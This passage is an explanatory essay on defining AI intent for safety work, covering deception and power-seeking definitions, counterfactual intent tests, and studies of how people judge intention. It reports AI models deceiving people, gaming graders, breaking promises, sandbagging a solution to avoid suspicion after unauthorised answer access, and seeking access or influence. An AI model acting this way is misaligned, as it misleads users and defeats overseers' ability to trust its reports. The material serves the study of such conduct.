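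If we compare his choice with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because staying at home would be as good only if both were guaranteed (5 + 3 = 8). But suppose everyone expected him to take the job his parents preferred, which is worth 6. If we compare his choice with that job, he intended only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

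As we saw, though, adding the moral choice does not make the chairman's harm intended. The harm would count as intended only if the norm changed the values we imagine him having, as it does in Quillien and German's definition.

### Norms in a safety measurement

There is a good argument for keeping norms out of safety measurements even if people use them competently. Suppose the fish that the factory system kills belong to a protected species, and most people say that it killed them intentionally. The government then reclassifies the species as a harmful pest. Killing the fish is now a helpful side effect, so people would probably stop calling it intentional. But the system has not changed. It would respond to the offer of a free filter exactly as before, so a measurement meant to predict its behaviour should give the same result.

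Norms could also make a safety rule circular. Ngo and colleagues raise this worry about criminal law, where the seriousness of a charge may depend on whether the defendant acted intentionally. If a terrible result makes jurors more likely to think he acted intentionally, the result counts against him twice. A regulator who banned AI systems from intentionally causing harm could make the same mistake. The shoes example has a mild version of this problem, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use intention to help determine moral responsibility, but also use a view about the right choice to help determine intention.

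One reply is that engineers can't avoid norms entirely. A factory has thousands of effects, such as slightly warming the air around it, and nobody will test whether the system intended each one. Someone has to decide which effects deserve attention, and Kelley thinks we use the ordinary concept of intention to do this. But norms can guide which effects engineers test without affecting the results.

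The shoes example suggests a better reply. The agent acted to keep his shoes clean *rather than* save two people, and even someone who thinks he had no duty to save them can accept this. The norm gave us a reason to make the comparison, but the agent's own values determined the answer. The circularity is therefore harmless if an engineer states which alternatives were compared, so that people with other norms can repeat the comparison with different alternatives.

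An engineer could deal with foreseen harm in a similar way, by reporting how much weight the system would have to give an outcome before it acted differently. If the cheap process saves 10 and the system values the fish at 2, it would have to value them more than five times as much to choose the expensive process. That figure stays the same when the government reclassifies the fish, although people may change their minds about how much weight the system ought to give them.

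## Do the disagreements matter for detecting deception and power-seeking?

False beliefs are harder to count than physical harms, and finding one isn't enough to establish deception as philosophers usually define it, because the deceiver must also have intended to cause the false belief. So the way engineers define intent affects which misleading outputs they will identify as deceptive.

### A definition that requires intent

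Philosophers traditionally say that to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt made this idea formal in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, break their definition into three conditions. One agent deceives another about a claim if:

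- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision
- the other agent falsely believes the claim
- it does not believe the claim itself

"Intentionally causes" has its counterfactual meaning here. Under this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false. The deceiver doesn't have to say anything untrue; as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* points out, true statements and omissions can deceive too.

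Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong nine times out of ten, and an attacker wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The attacker can't see the defender's strength, only whether it retreats. The defender gets 2 points if nobody attacks, plus 1 if it retreats when weak or stands firm when strong. A weak defender who stands firm gets 2, because the attacker assumes it is strong and doesn't attack. If the weak defender retreated, the attacker would attack and the defender would get only 1. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak defender would do better to retreat and get 3, so it stands firm to prevent an attack. The attacker acts on a false belief that the defender doesn't share, so all three conditions hold.

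Because the definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check for deception automatically. Sahbane and colleagues built a "shield" that tests a policy against the three conditions in every setting of a game, and accepts it during training only if it passes. They compared this with cutting the link between the agent's choice and the other agent's decision during training, which removes all influence. Both methods prevented deception in the war game. In another game, the agent could earn utility only by telling a partner which of three numbers to bet on, and it could occasionally gain by naming the wrong one. The agent learned to report the right number every time with the shield, but learned nothing useful when the link was cut.

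These games have a single round, and checking every setting in a realistic game would probably take too long. The shield also lets through any misleading policy that the definition doesn't count as deception.

### Two flattering reports

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to assess a plan for a bakery. The assistant calculates that the bakery will lose money. The user would give an accurate report an approval score of 6 and a flattering report that predicts a profit a score of 10. The assistant sends the flattering report, knowing that the user will believe it, and the user opens the bakery.

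In case A, approval depends on the user believing that the bakery will make a profit. In case B, approval depends only on tone, which is warm in the flattering report and dry in the accurate one, so the user's false belief is a by-product.

| What the assistant sends | Approval in case A | Approval in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering report | 10 | 10 |
| Accurate report | 6 | 6 |
| Accurate report, if the user were certain to hold the false belief anyway | 10 | 6 |

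In case A, if the user were certain to hold the false belief anyway, the accurate report would be just as good for the assistant, so the assistant intended the belief. In case B, the accurate report would still earn only 6, so the assistant did not intend the belief. The 2023 definition identifies beliefs by the decisions they lead to, which here is the decision to open the bakery. The assistant intentionally caused that decision only in case A, so only case A counts as deception under the definition.

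This verdict depends on modelling the user's decisions as separate variables. The user also decides how much to approve of the report, and the assistant intends that approval in both cases. If a modeller combined the approval and the opening of the bakery into one variable, case B would also count as deception under the definition.

If people judge the assistant as they judge the chairman, most would probably say that it misled the user intentionally in both cases, though nobody has surveyed them about it. Case B is unlikely to be rare. Thormann (2026) notes in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that a language model may flatter users simply because contradicting them led to bad ratings in training, not to make them believe anything false. A search that used the 2023 definition would then miss much of the flattery that users would complain about.

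### Two ways to get administrator access

We can build a similar pair for power. Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's files to a new server. In one version, the job is worth 10 to the agent if it has administrator access and 6 if it doesn't. Asking for access subtracts 1, so the agent asks and gets 9. If it were certain to have access anyway, it would get 10 by not asking, so by the counterfactual definition it intended to get access.

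In the other version, the agent chooses between a fast toolkit worth 9 and a slow one worth 6. Installing the fast toolkit happens to give it administrator access, which it never uses. If access were guaranteed, the slow toolkit would still be worth 6, so the agent did not intend to get access.

Both agents now have the same power over the company's files. If someone withdraws their access, the agent that wanted it has a reason to try any other route that costs less than 4, perhaps asking a different manager. The agent that got access by default has no reason to do anything.

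### What an overseer needs to know

An overseer who wants to prevent losses needs to know about all four cases. The user loses money on the bakery whether or not the assistant cared what they believed. An agent with access it doesn't need may find a use for it in its next task, and anyone who hijacks the agent gets that access too. An overseer can easily list who has access to what without a theory of intent.

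But the overseer also has to choose a remedy, which depends on what the system was aiming at.

| Change | Case A: approval depends on belief | Case B: approval depends on tone |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can write a warm, accurate report | It would earn 6, so the assistant still flatters | It would earn 10, so the assistant has no reason to mislead |
| The user plans to ask an accountant, and talking them out of it costs the assistant 1 | The assistant talks them out of it, for 9 instead of 6 | The assistant doesn't bother, because it gets 10 anyway |

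Teaching the assistant a kinder way to deliver bad news would solve the problem in case B but do nothing in case A, where the assistant would have a reason to keep the user away from anyone who might correct them.

The disagreement between the formal definition and ordinary judgments therefore matters most when an overseer reads a report that found no deception. An overseer who takes "deception" in its ordinary sense will think the report rules out case B. One remedy is to use the law's category of oblique intent, which would cover case B if the false belief was virtually certain to result, and another is to stop asking about intent.

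### Definitions without intent

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an AI system to literally have beliefs or goals. The system only has to cause false beliefs regularly, in a way we can explain by an outcome it has learned to promote. Both flattering reports count as deception if the assistant writes such reports regularly, because it is pursuing approval in both.

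Their clearest example also fits the counterfactual definition. CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, was playing as France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England it would defend it there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO would have had no reason to make England that promise if England had been certain to leave itself exposed anyway.

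Other examples fit less well. Park and colleagues also count it as deception when language models repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, because these models learned to imitate human text rather than to pursue the truth. By this standard, a model can deceive people by saying something it represents as true.

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) goes further and defines deception entirely by its effect on the audience. Under this definition, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think. Suppose the bakery's owner initially sees a 50 percent chance of a profit, but would put it at 20 percent under semi-ideal conditions. A report that raises the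 owner's estimate to 80 percent increases the gap from 30 points to 60, so it is deceptive whatever the assistant was aiming at.

Tarsney argues that people will keep disputing whether AI systems have mental states, and that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". The definition also doesn't require regulators to decide what is true. But Tarsney estimates that applying it directly to one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context to them.

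The drawback of defining deception without intent is that honest mistakes count as deception. Thormann imagines a language model that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, though there isn't. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and links to a forum post. By Tarsney's definition this answer is deceptive, even though the model said what it represents as true.

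Thormann proposes a compromise that replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states defined by how they combine to guide behaviour. Even a thermostat has such states, because its temperature reading and target setting can vary separately and together determine what it does. A system strategically deceives someone if it represents a claim as false, has a state that functions like a desire for the person to believe the claim, and these states cause its behaviour. The flattering report in case B isn't strategic deception, because nothing in the assistant functions like a desire for the user to believe in the bakery.

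*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues' paper, avoids attributing intentions but draws nearly the same line. It counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. In case A the false belief raises the user's approval, while in case B it leads the user to open a bakery, which doesn't benefit the assistant. So a definition can separate the two cases without the word "intent", as long as it still depends on whether the system gains from the false belief.

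| Definition | Case A | Case B | Seahorse emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 definition, with intent | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Thormann | Deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| The survey *AI Deception* | Deception | Not deception | Not deception, if it counts as hallucination |
| Park and colleagues | Deception | Deception | Deception if it comes from a habit of imitating text |
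| Tarsney | Deception | Deception | Deception |

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of *lying* by language models. Lying is usually a narrower idea than deception, because it requires a false statement. But a definition without intent needs another way to exclude false statements that users ask for, such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice quiz.

Tarsney concedes in a footnote that a system that intends to deceive may have deceptive effects in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. This matters a great deal to an overseer, because tests cover only some of the circumstances a system will meet. Thormann agrees that dangerous effects are dangerous whatever causes them, but argues that strategic deception is a better sign that a system can produce them reliably, because a strategic deceiver can adapt its behaviour to each listener.

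Failed attempts to deceive are another reason to keep some notion of aim. If the bakery's owner sees through the flattering report in case A, they form no false belief, so by the 2023 definition the assistant did not deceive them. An overseer would still want to know what the assistant tried to do, which Thormann calls *attempted* strategic deception. If we record only the effects on the user, we can't distinguish such an attempt from an honest mistake that nobody believed.

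### Mental vocabulary

All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask what an AI system is aiming at. Murray Shanahan warns against words like "believes" and "intends" partly because of role play. As Thormann explains, Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a language model may be playing a character, in which case we could attribute beliefs and desires to the character without attributing them to the model.

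In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader criticism of research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, but after watching hours of recordings, he concluded that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

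Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers are making similar mistakes. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. But it might also have been playing badly. In another study, a model that had written promotional comments for a company didn't mention this when asked to report unethical requests. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have classed the request as unethical.

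Summerfield and colleagues also question a famous example that Park and colleagues use, in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it by claiming to have impaired vision. They say that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing, and that nobody has published the prompts. Without the prompts, we can't tell how far GPT-4 was following hints.

The counterfactual definition answers part of this criticism because it specifies what evidence would count against a claim about intent. If a model lied to get a worker's help, it should have less reason to lie when the worker is certain to help anyway. Comparing the two cases provides the sort of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues want. It also lets engineers state their findings without mental words, by reporting that the model made the false claim only when the worker's help depended on it.

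Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, allow for this approach by distinguishing "as-if" descriptions of goals, which a system's performance can support, from claims that it has intentions in a stronger sense. A safety engineer usually needs only the as-if description. Thormann also reports an argument that we explain language models' behavior better by referring to beliefs and desires than by referring to weights and token predictions, though other philosophers dispute this.

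Role play remains a problem despite these replies. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. We can't infer much from the performance about what the actor will do offstage. A test of intent in a fictional scenario might correctly identify the character's aim. Engineers could then use the result to predict what the model will do in similar scenarios, but they would need separate evidence before expecting the same aim elsewhere.

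### Fixing an outcome to see what changes

The behavioural test that Ward and colleagues tried on GPT-4 in 2024 looks at whether a system changes course once an outcome is guaranteed. Write $\Gamma(M)$ for the policy a system follows in situation $M$, and $M_Y$ for the same situation with the outcomes $Y$ guaranteed. The system behaviourally intends an outcome in $Y$ if

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_Y)$$

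and if $Y$ is minimal, both in the outcomes it includes and in the settings where it guarantees them. The tester doesn't need to know the system's utilities.

Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their utility-based definition under two assumptions. The first is that the system follows the best policy available in every changed situation. If it switches policy once an outcome is guaranteed, the new policy must then be at least as good as the old one. The guarantee doesn't change the old policy's value, because it only fixes what that policy would have produced anyway. So the new policy with the guarantee is at least as good as the old one without it, which is what the utility-based definition requires. The second assumption is that the system keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better, so it switches when the two are tied.

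Real systems meet these assumptions only roughly, and even a thermostat can pass the test. If someone keeps a room warm with a stove, the thermostat turns the heating off, so it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and say attributing intent is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

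They applied the test to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it kept running to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin had not changed its policy, so by the test it had not been running in order to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so by the test it did intend to get the coin.

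The first agent's behaviour shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because nobody checked every combination of outcomes that includes the coin.

They also told GPT-4 that its goal was to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed and stopped hinting when the user suggested a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. In another version, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on once the user had said it, so it treated "monkey" as an instrumental goal. Summerfield and colleagues could reply that GPT-4 was following instructions. That is true, and because the instructions specified the goal, the experiment can be used to check whether the test identifies it correctly.

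The request to translate French instructions for making C-4 is a harder case. GPT-4 refused it only once the user claimed to know the instructions already. Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user mentioned C-4, much as Chisholm's nephew did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between its aims of being helpful and harmless, in which case it may have intended to pass on the knowledge.

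The second interpretation is a problem for any test that changes the prompt. The tester wants to hold one outcome fixed without changing the system's aims, but a language model treats the added sentence as part of its instructions. In the bakery example, an assistant told that the user is already convinced might start writing accurate reports because it no longer gains from the false belief, or because it takes the sentence as a hint that someone is checking its honesty.

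### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test whether models do what their developers want or what the *grader* rewards, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs without using the prompt. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. When the researchers put a conflict between them into the prompt, some models treated it as a test and chose the side they thought the tester would prefer.

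They therefore trained models further on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. These described what various authorities reward or prefer, but never how AI models behave, so that a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

Describing only the grader's preferences did not work. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. To solve this, the researchers taught one copy of a model that the grader prefers a style of code and users prefer the opposite, and taught another copy the reverse. If the grader's preference makes a difference, the two copies will behave differently, and a wish to please users can't explain a shift towards what the grader prefers.

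Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome an existing leaning. They also tested a model whose training by another group had taught it to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

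The main experiment used versions of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
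|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. In one example, it recalled that the leadership condemned broken promises, reasoned that the tests would fail unless it edited the file, and wrote "This is explicit deception" before going ahead. The pattern was similar in a task where the model had to falsify reports to succeed. On questions of coding style, conflicts involving the grader also had a growing effect during training, but conflicts between other authorities had little more effect at the end than at the beginning.

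This experiment handles the problem from the translation case better than a single changed prompt does, because it compares two opposite changes instead of a change with no change. Both sets of documents also had an unwanted effect. They made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. But both copies received documents about honesty, so this effect can't easily explain the gap between them.

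The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A small gap would be hard to interpret, because the model might have no goal involving the grader or might have failed to recall the documents. Future models may also detect that someone has altered their beliefs.

The experiment also doesn't distinguish between our two bakery cases, because the assistant seeks approval in both and so could count as reward-seeking in both. Researchers could separate them by using documents that describe what approval depends on. Suppose an assistant comes to believe from these documents that users reward warmth whether or not they are convinced. If it then writes warm, accurate reports, it had been misleading users only as a means to approval.

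The results also matter for detecting power-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may please its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Such a model has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect what it cares about. The researchers' measurement doesn't distinguish this model from one that values the grader's approval for its own sake, though an overseer would expect the two to behave very differently after gaining control of their own training.

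### What recent evaluations count

Researchers who build deception detectors tend to include an aim in their definitions. Thormann quotes Smith and colleagues (2025), who count a system as deceptive only if it systematically attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. They exclude learned reflexes, in which a model gives a trained response without trying to make anyone believe anything. Case B would probably fall outside their definition.

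Højmark and colleagues used two honesty tests that instead record an act, such as breaking a promise or fabricating a report. An act is easier to score, and the score doesn't depend on a theory of intent.

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now also contain evidence about what models represent internally. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The June card for Claude Fable 5 reports that when researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

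Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a better example of a model trying to mislead a grader, rather than just being aware of one. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles case A, since the worse solution was worth submitting only for the false impression it would give. The evidence is the reason the model gave, which a researcher could test by making certain that nobody would check.

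Evaluators could add a similar comparison to the promise test. The current version requires the model to make the promise, so evaluators can't tell from a high rate of broken promises whether the model wanted the supervisor to believe them. In a second version, the supervisor could let the work continue with or without a promise. If the model then stopped making promises it was going to break, it had probably been making them to get the supervisor's permission.

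## Whose judgments would set the standard?

Engineers, judges and members of the public may all read a company's report on what its AI system intended, and they don't all use the word "intentionally" in the same way. Anyone who wants a definition to match people's judgments therefore has to say which people. Lay people disagree with one another, and it isn't clear that training should disqualify a person's judgments, so even the obvious choice of ordinary judgments is open to question.

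### Lay people and jurors

Nearly one in ten people in the large German survey disagreed with the majority view that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. About 70 percent of 12-person juries picked at random from such a population would include at least one person who disagreed.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, take minorities like this as a sign that lay people have more than one concept of intentional action. They mention other researchers who counted "two and a half" concepts. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde worry that two defendants who did the same thing could get different verdicts because their jurors use the word "intentional" differently.

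Courts try to prevent this by giving jurors definitions. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested how well the Model Penal Code's definitions work in *Sorting Guilty Minds*. They wrote 150 very short stories about a man called John. In one, he drops planks on a bike trail and causes two bikers to crash. Each story stated John's state of mind almost outright, for example that he was "virtually certain" of the harm. 201 Americans each read 30 of the stories with the definitions in front of them and chose the definition that best fitted each story.

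| John's state of mind | Definition, in brief | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | His aim is to cause the result | 78% |
| Knowing | He is aware that the result is practically certain | 50% |
| Reckless | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk | 40% |
| Negligent | He carelessly fails to notice such a risk | 48% |
| Blameless | None of the above | 88% |

Guessing would have produced about 20 percent in each row, so these people understood some of the distinctions. They were good at recognising purpose, which the counterfactual definitions try to capture. They did much worse with harm that John foresaw but didn't aim at, and especially struggled to tell knowledge from recklessness. Nine professors of criminal law sorted the same stories with 84 percent accuracy. Real jurors have a harder task, because witnesses don't tell them, as the stories did, that the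 defendant was "virtually certain" of a result.

*The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports further experiments with more than 1,600 people, in which small changes to the wording of the definitions made participants significantly better at recognising recklessness. So the standard that jurors apply depends partly on who drafts their instructions. Even with the better wording, participants punished knowing and reckless harm about equally.

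*Decoding Guilty Minds* is more encouraging. It reports that jury-eligible Americans can largely apply the legal categories with little training. But MacLeod, in *Belief States in Criminal Law*, argues that terms such as "knew" depend more on context and moral evaluation than courts assume, even when jurors follow their instructions exactly.

Some lay judgments count more as intentional than any of the definitions we have considered. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley about an employer whose worker is electrocuted during an emergency repair. In one version, the employer thought there was a 3 percent chance of injury, yet 35 percent of participants said he acted intentionally. Neither the counterfactual definitions nor Ashton's oblique intent would count this as intentional.

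### Judges and lawyers

Even experienced judges, who might apply the concept better than lay people, answered differently about harm and help. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave both versions of the chairman's story to 36 French judges with an average of nearly 17 years in the profession. 86 percent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 11 percent said that he helped it intentionally. This gap is at least as large as the one Knobe found among people in a Manhattan park. Each judge read both stories and could have compared them, yet 78 percent answered the two questions differently.

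The sample is small, and only about a third of the judges the researchers contacted replied. A similar survey of 59 French lawyers found a narrower gap, with 59 percent calling the harm intentional and 21 percent calling the help intentional.

A second experiment produced a more troubling result. Another 32 French judges read about the mayor of a beach town who approves a new road and says he doesn't care at all about the environment. In one version the construction disturbs some animals for a while, and in the other it kills them. Asked to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the mayor intentionally harmed the environment, the judges gave an average of 3.3 for the mild version and 5.2 for the severe one.

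This *severity effect* is harder to defend than the side-effect asymmetry. One can reasonably hold that foreseeing a harmful result is enough for intention, but it is much stranger to hold that the amount of harm matters. As Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out, whether someone broke a vase intentionally could then depend on what the vase was worth. A law that adopted this concept would have to state, for each crime, how much damage is needed for foresight to count as intent.

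The severity of the harm may not fully explain the effect, however. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, suspected that some readers of the mild version thought the mayor had done no harm at all. They repeated the experiment in Germany with 80 advanced law students and 80 lay people. The lay people's average rating rose from 4.5 in the mild version to 6.0 in the severe one, while the law students' rose only from 4.2 to 4.95. Five law students who read the mild version said the environment had not been harmed. Without those five, the law students' ratings no longer differed significantly between the two versions.

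The researchers then wrote four new stories, each with a mild and a severe version that both involved clear harm. In one, a hospital's chief physician tests a drug that makes patients lose either 10 percent of their hearing or all of it. Among 194 law students and 200 lay people, severity no longer had a significant effect. But the law students saw little difference between the versions, rating the harm at 5.4 out of 7 in the mild ones and 5.7 in the severe ones, which weakens this evidence. Prochownik and colleagues accept that a starker contrast might bring the effect back.

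They also point out that German criminal law can treat a foreseen harm as intentional even if the defendant didn't want it. A German lawyer who says the chairman harmed the environment intentionally may therefore be applying her training correctly. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde say criminal law normally requires the defendant to have wanted the result, which would make the same answer a mistake. So we have to choose a legal system before we can use lawyers' answers to find the expert standard.

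Another influence, the defendant's character, seems to persist despite legal training. Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* reports five experiments, with 1,446 participants in total, comparing morally good and bad directors who cause the same harmful side effect. Both lay people and legal professionals judged that the bad directors acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly. Bad character may be some evidence of what a director wanted, but it's hard to see why it should affect judgments of what he knew.

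### Philosophers and AI developers

Researchers who build formal definitions often rely on philosophers' judgments about cases such as Chisholm's nephew. Some philosophers defend this practice by comparing themselves to mathematicians or chess players, whose judgments in their own field are better than other people's. According to Prochownik and colleagues, experiments so far haven't shown that philosophers' intuitions about cases are more reliable than anyone else's.

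Philosophers also disagree about what intention is, and the lecture slides *We Lack a Shared Understanding* list some of their disputes. Davidson thought an intention is a mental state, but Thompson did not. Velleman thought it is a kind of belief, but Bratman did not. Harman held that intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, which Levy denies.

These disputes affect the verdicts we have been discussing. If Harman is right, an assassin who thinks he will almost certainly miss doesn't intend to kill his target, whereas he can intend to under Ward and colleagues' definition and in English law. An engineer who defers to philosophers therefore has to choose which ones, and that choice will decide some cases in advance.

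AI developers are another possible source of expert judgment, though these surveys of experts covered only judges, lawyers and law students. Developers know things about a system that lay people don't, such as what its training rewarded and how it behaves when someone changes its situation. But developers who defined machine intent would also be helping to decide how responsible they are themselves. In one experiment in Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after its developer had skipped security tests, and they thought that the developer had caused the losses about as much as the AI had.

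### Different cultures

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde describe the side-effect asymmetry as robust across cultures, but Kelley notes that some cultures show the reverse. The evidence on legal categories is also mixed. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Justin Levinson looked for cultural differences in how people judge defendants' states of mind. In most of the study's stories, people's responses didn't match the Model Penal Code's predictions, regardless of their culture.

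Translation makes these comparisons difficult. Even in English, Knobe got very different answers about the chairman when he replaced "intentionally" with "intention". A translator's choice of word could therefore create an apparent cultural difference or hide a real one.

Suppose better surveys did find that most people in one country say the factory system killed the fish intentionally, while most people in another say it didn't. The two countries could reasonably have different pollution rules, as countries do now. But a safety engineer who took the local majority's judgment as the standard would have to report different intentions for the same software in each country.

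### Language models as judges

A company could also ask a language model whether its AI systems acted intentionally. This would be much cheaper than a survey, and the model could review millions of records that no jury would read.

However, a model isn't a standard independent of people. It learned how to use "intentionally" from human writing, and its developers then trained it to give some kinds of answers rather than others. If its verdicts are meant to stand in for lay people's, someone has to check them against lay people's answers. The chairman's story would be a poor test, because a model may have been trained on published discussions of it and could repeat the usual result without being able to judge a new case. New stories that vary the severity of the harm or the agent's character would be more informative.

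The company would also have to decide whether the model should copy those influences. A model that faithfully imitates lay judgment might call a bad director's side effect more intentional than a good director's. If the company tells the model to ignore character, the company's instruction sets the standard. The model might also give whatever answer it thinks the company wants, as some models did in Højmark and colleagues' experiments when they suspected a test.

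### A robot in a potato field

Most of the studies so far asked about humans. To match a definition to judgments about AI, we also need to know whether people judge a machine as they would judge a person who did the same thing.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this with a story similar to the one about the factory and the fish. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and, to increase the yield, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, another company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In some versions, a dry season leaves many people seriously ill. In others, heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

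The researchers analysed answers from 513 people in the United States. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made little difference to how far participants agreed that Jarvis *knew* about the pollution or *wanted* it. They also thought the action was about equally wrong in each case.

They blamed the robot somewhat less, mainly when people fell ill. Oddly, when the robot knew about the risk, they blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human who can take responsibility, and so are reluctant to blame the robot. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference in blame between the two outcomes was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the risk, and not significant when it didn't.

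The researchers asked whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether Jarvis wanted it, but not whether Jarvis intended it. Even when Jarvis knew about the pollution, the average rating for wanting it was below the middle of the scale for all three agents. This fits the counterfactual definitions, under which none of the three intended the pollution. But most people agree that the chairman didn't aim to harm the environment and still say that he harmed it intentionally. This experiment doesn't show whether they would say the same about a robot.

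Other studies that Stuart and Kneer discuss did ask about intentions, and the answers depended on the kind of intention. In one, people were as willing to attribute an intention to deceive to a robot as to a human. In another, people refused to attribute artistic intentions to AI systems, even though they accepted that the systems' output could be art.

### Hacking on instruction

Carro and Lagnado used stories in which hacking bank accounts leads to financial losses, and varied how much the AI system decides for itself. About 160 people rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

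- In the *low agency* version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it obeys. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 against 62).
- In the *medium agency* version, the user tells the AI to make money, and it decides to hack the accounts. The AI now scored 80 and the user 51.
- In the *high agency* version, the AI decides that having more money would increase its influence over society, and hacks the accounts to get it. The AI scored 78 and the user 48.

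A safety engineer would see a large difference between the last two versions. An AI that wants money because a user asked for it has no reason to continue once the user has enough, while one that wants money to gain influence has a reason to look for influence elsewhere, perhaps by persuading people on a large scale. By the counterfactual definition, only the power-seeking AI intended to gain influence. Yet participants rated the two almost equally as causes and gave them about the same blame (74 and 73).

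Carro and Lagnado measured causation, blame, how foreseeable the losses were, and how likely the losses would have been without each agent. They did not ask about intention, so people may still have noticed the power-seeking. The ratings show only that a definition of intent fitted to people's judgments of cause or blame could miss a difference that matters for safety.

A further experiment with 160 people swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table compares the ratings for an AI and a human in the same role.

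| What the agent did | Cause: AI | Cause: human | Blame: AI | Blame: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 56 | 82 | 57 | 87 |
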